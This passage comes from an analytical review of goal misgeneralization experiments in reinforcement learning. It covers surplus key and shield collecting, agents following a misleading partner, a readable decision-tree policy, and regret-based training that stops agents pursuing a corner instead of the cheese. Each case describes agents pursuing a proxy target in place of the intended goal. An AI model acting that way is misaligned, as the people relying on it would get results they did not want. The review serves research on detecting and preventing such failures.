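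None of this weakens the case that the agents pursue a target. Trained agents typically needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, and most were this quick whichever object they preferred. Agents trained with different seeds still went to an object, though not always the same one. These mazes are too small to test detours well, and the original experiment, with mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, provides better evidence.

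### Surplus keys and surplus shields

In Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the Procgen game Heist, the agent picks up keys in a maze and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward.

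Collecting several keys in a row can be efficient. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that a short detour for a second key can pay off if it lets the agent reach the next chest sooner. Only keys beyond the number of remaining chests are certain to be wasted. The test levels in their version of the game had 10 keys and 3 chests, so they recorded how many keys the agent carried on average. Carrying more than three suggests that it collects too many.

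The game displays the keys an agent is carrying as icons in the top-right corner of the image. The original agent also occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, leaving the remaining chests closed.

This suggests cue-following because the icons resemble real keys only in appearance. They lie outside the maze, and going toward them never helped the agent open a chest. The icons were in effect an accidental moved-landmark test, since they put the cue where a real key could not be, and the agent followed the cue.

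Training may explain why the agent had not learned to ignore the icons. Chests were plentiful, so it could use most keys soon after finding them and rarely saw a row of unused keys. But Langosco and colleagues do not report how often the mistake occurred, and nobody has moved the display to another corner to see whether the agent follows it.

In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the network receives carried keys and maze keys in separate grids of numbers, which should make the two easy to tell apart. Agents still collected too many keys, so the surplus collecting doesn't depend on confusing icons with keys, and an agent can be a cue-follower and still find its way to real keys through a maze.

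In Monster Gridworld, a simpler case from Shah and colleagues, the agent also collects something it no longer needs. It moves on an open 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappear.

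One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experience without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

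The number of shields collected by accident serves as a baseline, like the invisible coin in CoinRun, and the agents with short training collected more than that. Their preference for shields was partial, since they also collected many apples. Shah and colleagues place what these agents learned midway between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters."

In Monster Gridworld, the shields lay in various directions from the agent, so a directional bias explains its behavior poorly. But the open grid requires no detours, and stepping toward the nearest shield would produce the same behavior. The environment is a reasonable test of trade-offs but provides almost no evidence about route-finding.

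### Following a misleading partner

In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent that followed a misleading partner around the colored spheres observed its past reward, so it had information about the penalties at every step. Training did not reward it for following a partner as such, but it did have to predict the partner's relative position as an extra training task, which probably made the partner easier to follow.

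A directional bias can't explain this behavior, because the agent's path changed with the partner's. The agent could have learned either to stay with the partner or to visit the spheres in the order the partner shows. The test with the misleading partner doesn't distinguish between these rules, because that partner stayed for the whole episode, so both rules produce the same path.

The training episodes help to show whether the agent's target is the partner or the spheres. In these episodes, the partner disappeared at a random moment and the agent had to continue alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it could still recall the demonstrated route long after the partner had left. An agent that only stayed close to a visible partner would have had nothing to follow. Unlike the agents in CoinRun and the mazes,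 this one has a memory, and it apparently uses the partner to learn which spheres to visit. A good test would be to remove a misleading partner halfway through an episode. If the agent kept visiting the spheres in the wrong order, its targets would be the spheres.

While the partner is present, the agent can get around the obstacles in this world by copying the path the partner has already found, so its success in doing so is weaker evidence of route-finding than it seems.

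The penalties don't make this a clean trade-off test either. The agent would have had to find the correct order by trial and error, which training with a reliable partner had made unnecessary. Its persistence may reflect a strong preference for the partner's route, or it may only mean that the agent had not learned to explore when a partner was present.

### A policy small enough to read

In all the cases so far, researchers had to infer from behavior what the agent was responding to. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids this by replacing the neural network with a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question is about whether a certain object is on a certain square of the three-by-three area the agent sees, so a person can read the whole policy. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based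 Models with Gradient Descent*, includes the same case study.

The agent played DistShift, a small grid level with strips of lava. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree controlling the agent reached the goal consistently. When the researchers read the tree, they found that it had learned not to step into lava, but not how to go around it. It had also learned to keep an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck.

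They present this as goal misgeneralization, but it fits the definition badly. An agent that stops in front of lava has lost the skill that matters most in this level, which looks more like a capability failure. Training in DistShift also used a single layout, so it lacked the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. They warn that without variety, agents tend to memorize simple action sequences.

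"Memorized action pattern" is a closer description, though the tree doesn't store a list of moves. It responds to nearby squares with a rule that happens to lead to the goal in one layout. Orseau and colleagues call this kind of policy a device, and it resembles the wall-follower that their method classified as one.

The moved lava and the tree both count against the idea that the agent is heading for the old corner. A defender of the original label could still argue that it is, and that it has kept some skills, because it avoids lava and follows walls. Where the agent got stuck would matter here. If only the goal moved, an agent following the wall might walk to the top-right corner and stay there, just as an agent with a corner target would. But an agent heading for the corner should have tried to get past the moved lava. The tree is stronger evidence, because its rule, as the researchers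 describe it, includes neither the goal nor the corner, and an agent that sees only a few squares can't see a distant corner to head for.

Neural-network policies also got stuck in the altered levels. This doesn't show that they had learned the same rule, because many different policies fail this way. After the researchers retrained the tree on levels with random goals and lava, the tree solved such levels by walking into the goal when it found it and avoiding lava and walls. A decision tree can therefore learn the task, and the original failure came from the training level.

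### Measuring reward under the proxy

Most reports of misgeneralization rely on a low score in new levels, but an agent that is lost will also score low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues dealt with this by scoring their agents twice. In their main environment, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese on a 13-by-13 grid, and in most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner. After training, they put the cheese elsewhere and scored the agent on reaching it. They then calculated what the agent would have earned under a second reward, never used in training, that gives 1 point for reaching the top-left corner for the first time.

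They also checked how well the agents did when the cheese was in the corner. Together, the three measurements separate several possibilities.

| What the agent learned | Cheese reward, cheese in corner | Cheese reward, cheese elsewhere | Corner reward, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the cheese | High | High | Low |
| To reach the corner | High | Low | High |
| Skills that fail when the cheese moves | High | Low | Low |
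| To move up and left, stepping round small obstacles | High | Low | High |

An incompetent agent earns little under either reward, because wandering or standing still rarely leads to the corner. An agent that misses the cheese but collects the corner reward must be able to navigate. With standard training and few misplaced pieces of cheese, the agents showed the second pattern, so incompetence can't be the main reason for their low scores.

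The last row of the table makes it hard to conclude that the agents had a target, because a directional bias with local obstacle avoidance could produce the same scores. The mouse started on random squares, but the corner lies in the direction of the bias from all of them, as in the Procgen mazes.

The walls don't help much, because scattered blocks seldom form deep dead ends. The generator makes each square a wall with probability 1/4, independently of the others, so away from the edges, the squares above and to the left of an open square are both walls with probability 1/16. An agent that could move only up or left would soon get stuck, but a small sidestep would usually be enough to free it. The Procgen mazes, with their long corridors, are a harder test.

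Another environment in the same study gives better evidence for a target. The mouse is again looking for cheese, but in training the cheese usually sits on a randomly placed dish. In the test levels, the researchers separated the cheese from the dish. Agents that had standard training, with few levels where the two were apart, went to the dish and collected a high reward for reaching it. The dish had no fixed direction or location, so neither a directional bias nor a fixed place can explain this. As with the yellow gem, the agents found their way to a cue.

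However, the researchers showed the dish in six identical layers of the input and the cheese in only one, to produce a clear case of misgeneralization. The result is therefore weak evidence about which of two equally visible objects an agent would prefer.

### Why rare counterexamples may not correct the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to prevent misgeneralization, and their argument explains why an agent can keep the wrong target even when some training levels contradict it. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels has the cheese away from the corner. An agent that perfectly pursues the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1%, the agent earns within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training that stops within that margin may never correct its target.

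They propose training on regret instead. The regret of a policy in a level is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in level θ, with later reward counting for less, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and adds more of them to the training. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels become common even if they were rare at first. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret will also come within ε of the best average reward on any mix of these levels.

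Standard training in the corner environment produced misgeneralizing agents until about 10% of the levels had misplaced cheese. All the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization at 1%. The strongest method, which edited levels and used the exact maximum reward for each, still avoided it when only 1 in 100,000 levels had misplaced cheese. The weaker ones failed when misplaced cheese became rare enough that the adversary could hardly find any.

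The threshold for standard training depends on the environment. It was about 10% for Keys and Chests but only 1% for the dish, and in CoinRun, misplacing 2% of the coins already made a large difference. These figures help predict when an agent will learn the wrong thing, but not whether that thing is a direction or a place.

### A claim about position without a test of position

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) describes another attempt at prevention, which led to a stronger claim about what agents learn. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained agents in the Procgen maze with cheese in top-right regions of different sizes, up to 10. Two-thirds of the way through training, they showed sample runs to the language model GPT-4 and asked what might go wrong in other mazes. In 80% of queries, its answer included the point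 that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of these runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished training in the original levels with this learned reward. For seven of the region sizes, it did better in the test mazes than an agent trained only on the game's reward. The improvement was largest with a region of size 4. The feedback made no difference when the cheese was always in one square.

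They write in their discussion that "the agent always learns a location rather a feature," whatever the training method, but their measurements don't establish this. They report the reward in training and test mazes but not how often the agent reached the corner, which they could have counted in the 158 runs they collected for GPT-4. They therefore have no equivalent of the corner reward that Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated.

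"Always" is also hard to reconcile with their own results, since they report that with larger regions the agent learned a goal that carried over to new mazes even without feedback. The yellow-line agent, from the same game, is another counterexample, because it learned to rely on a visible feature when location did not predict reward.

They suggest that position may be easier to learn because the game provides it as coordinates, but coordinates appear only in the text version of the mazes they prepared for GPT-4. If their agent received the usual Procgen image, it had to work out positions from the picture, just as it had to find the cheese. Their other suggestion, that the cheese may not stand out enough, fits better with the finding that shrinking the image can erase whole objects.

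### Turning the map around

Reflecting or rotating a level is an easy way to expose a directional preference, because it changes the required moves but not the difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model in the study by Arghal and colleagues, handled such changes. But it was pursuing the goal it had been told to reach, so it is a comparison for the misgeneralizing agents rather than another case of misgeneralization.

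Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's image upside down but left the world and the effects of its actions unchanged. The agent therefore saw its own movements reversed, so its getting stuck is not evidence that it prefers any direction. To test the corner agents properly, researchers would have to reflect the level itself, including the maze and the starting square, and make sure the "up" action still moves the agent up. They could then see whether a fixed-corner agent that starts in the top-right square stays there, goes to the opposite corner or loses its way.

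### The cases against the tests

No study in this group includes an overshoot test. Keys and shields disappear when the agent touches them, touching the dish ends the episode, and the outer walls keep a mouse from going past a corner. An experimenter could run such a test with a gem that stays in place and lets the mouse keep walking, though the mouse was never trained to stop there.

In the table, "passed" means the agent behaved as an agent with a target should, even if the researchers did not set out to run that test.

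| Case | Detour | Overshoot | Displacement of agent or object | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line, large mazes | Mostly passed; occasionally stuck | Not tested | Passed; objects in random places | Gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Yellow gem or colored line, 5-by-5 mazes | Not tested; no dead ends | Not tested | Passed; objects in random places | Preference depends on seed and line color |
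| Keys and Chests | Passed for keys, without counts | Not tested | Passed; objects in random places | Surplus keys before the last chest |
| Monster Gridworld | Not tested; no walls | Not tested | Passed; shields in various places | More shields at the cost of apples |
| Misleading partner | Unclear; the partner leads the way | Not tested | Path changes with the partner's | Follows despite penalties, without knowing the right order |
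| DistShift decision tree | Failed; does not go round moved lava | Not tested | Failed when the goal moved; start not varied | Not tested |
| Cheese in the top-left corner | Mostly short detours | Not tested | Random starts, but the corner is always up or left | Corner over cheese; bias not ruled out |
| Cheese and dish | Mostly short detours | Not tested | Passed; dish in random places | Dish over cheese, with the dish made more prominent |
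| Procgen maze with GPT-4 feedback | Arrival at the corner not reported | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested separately |
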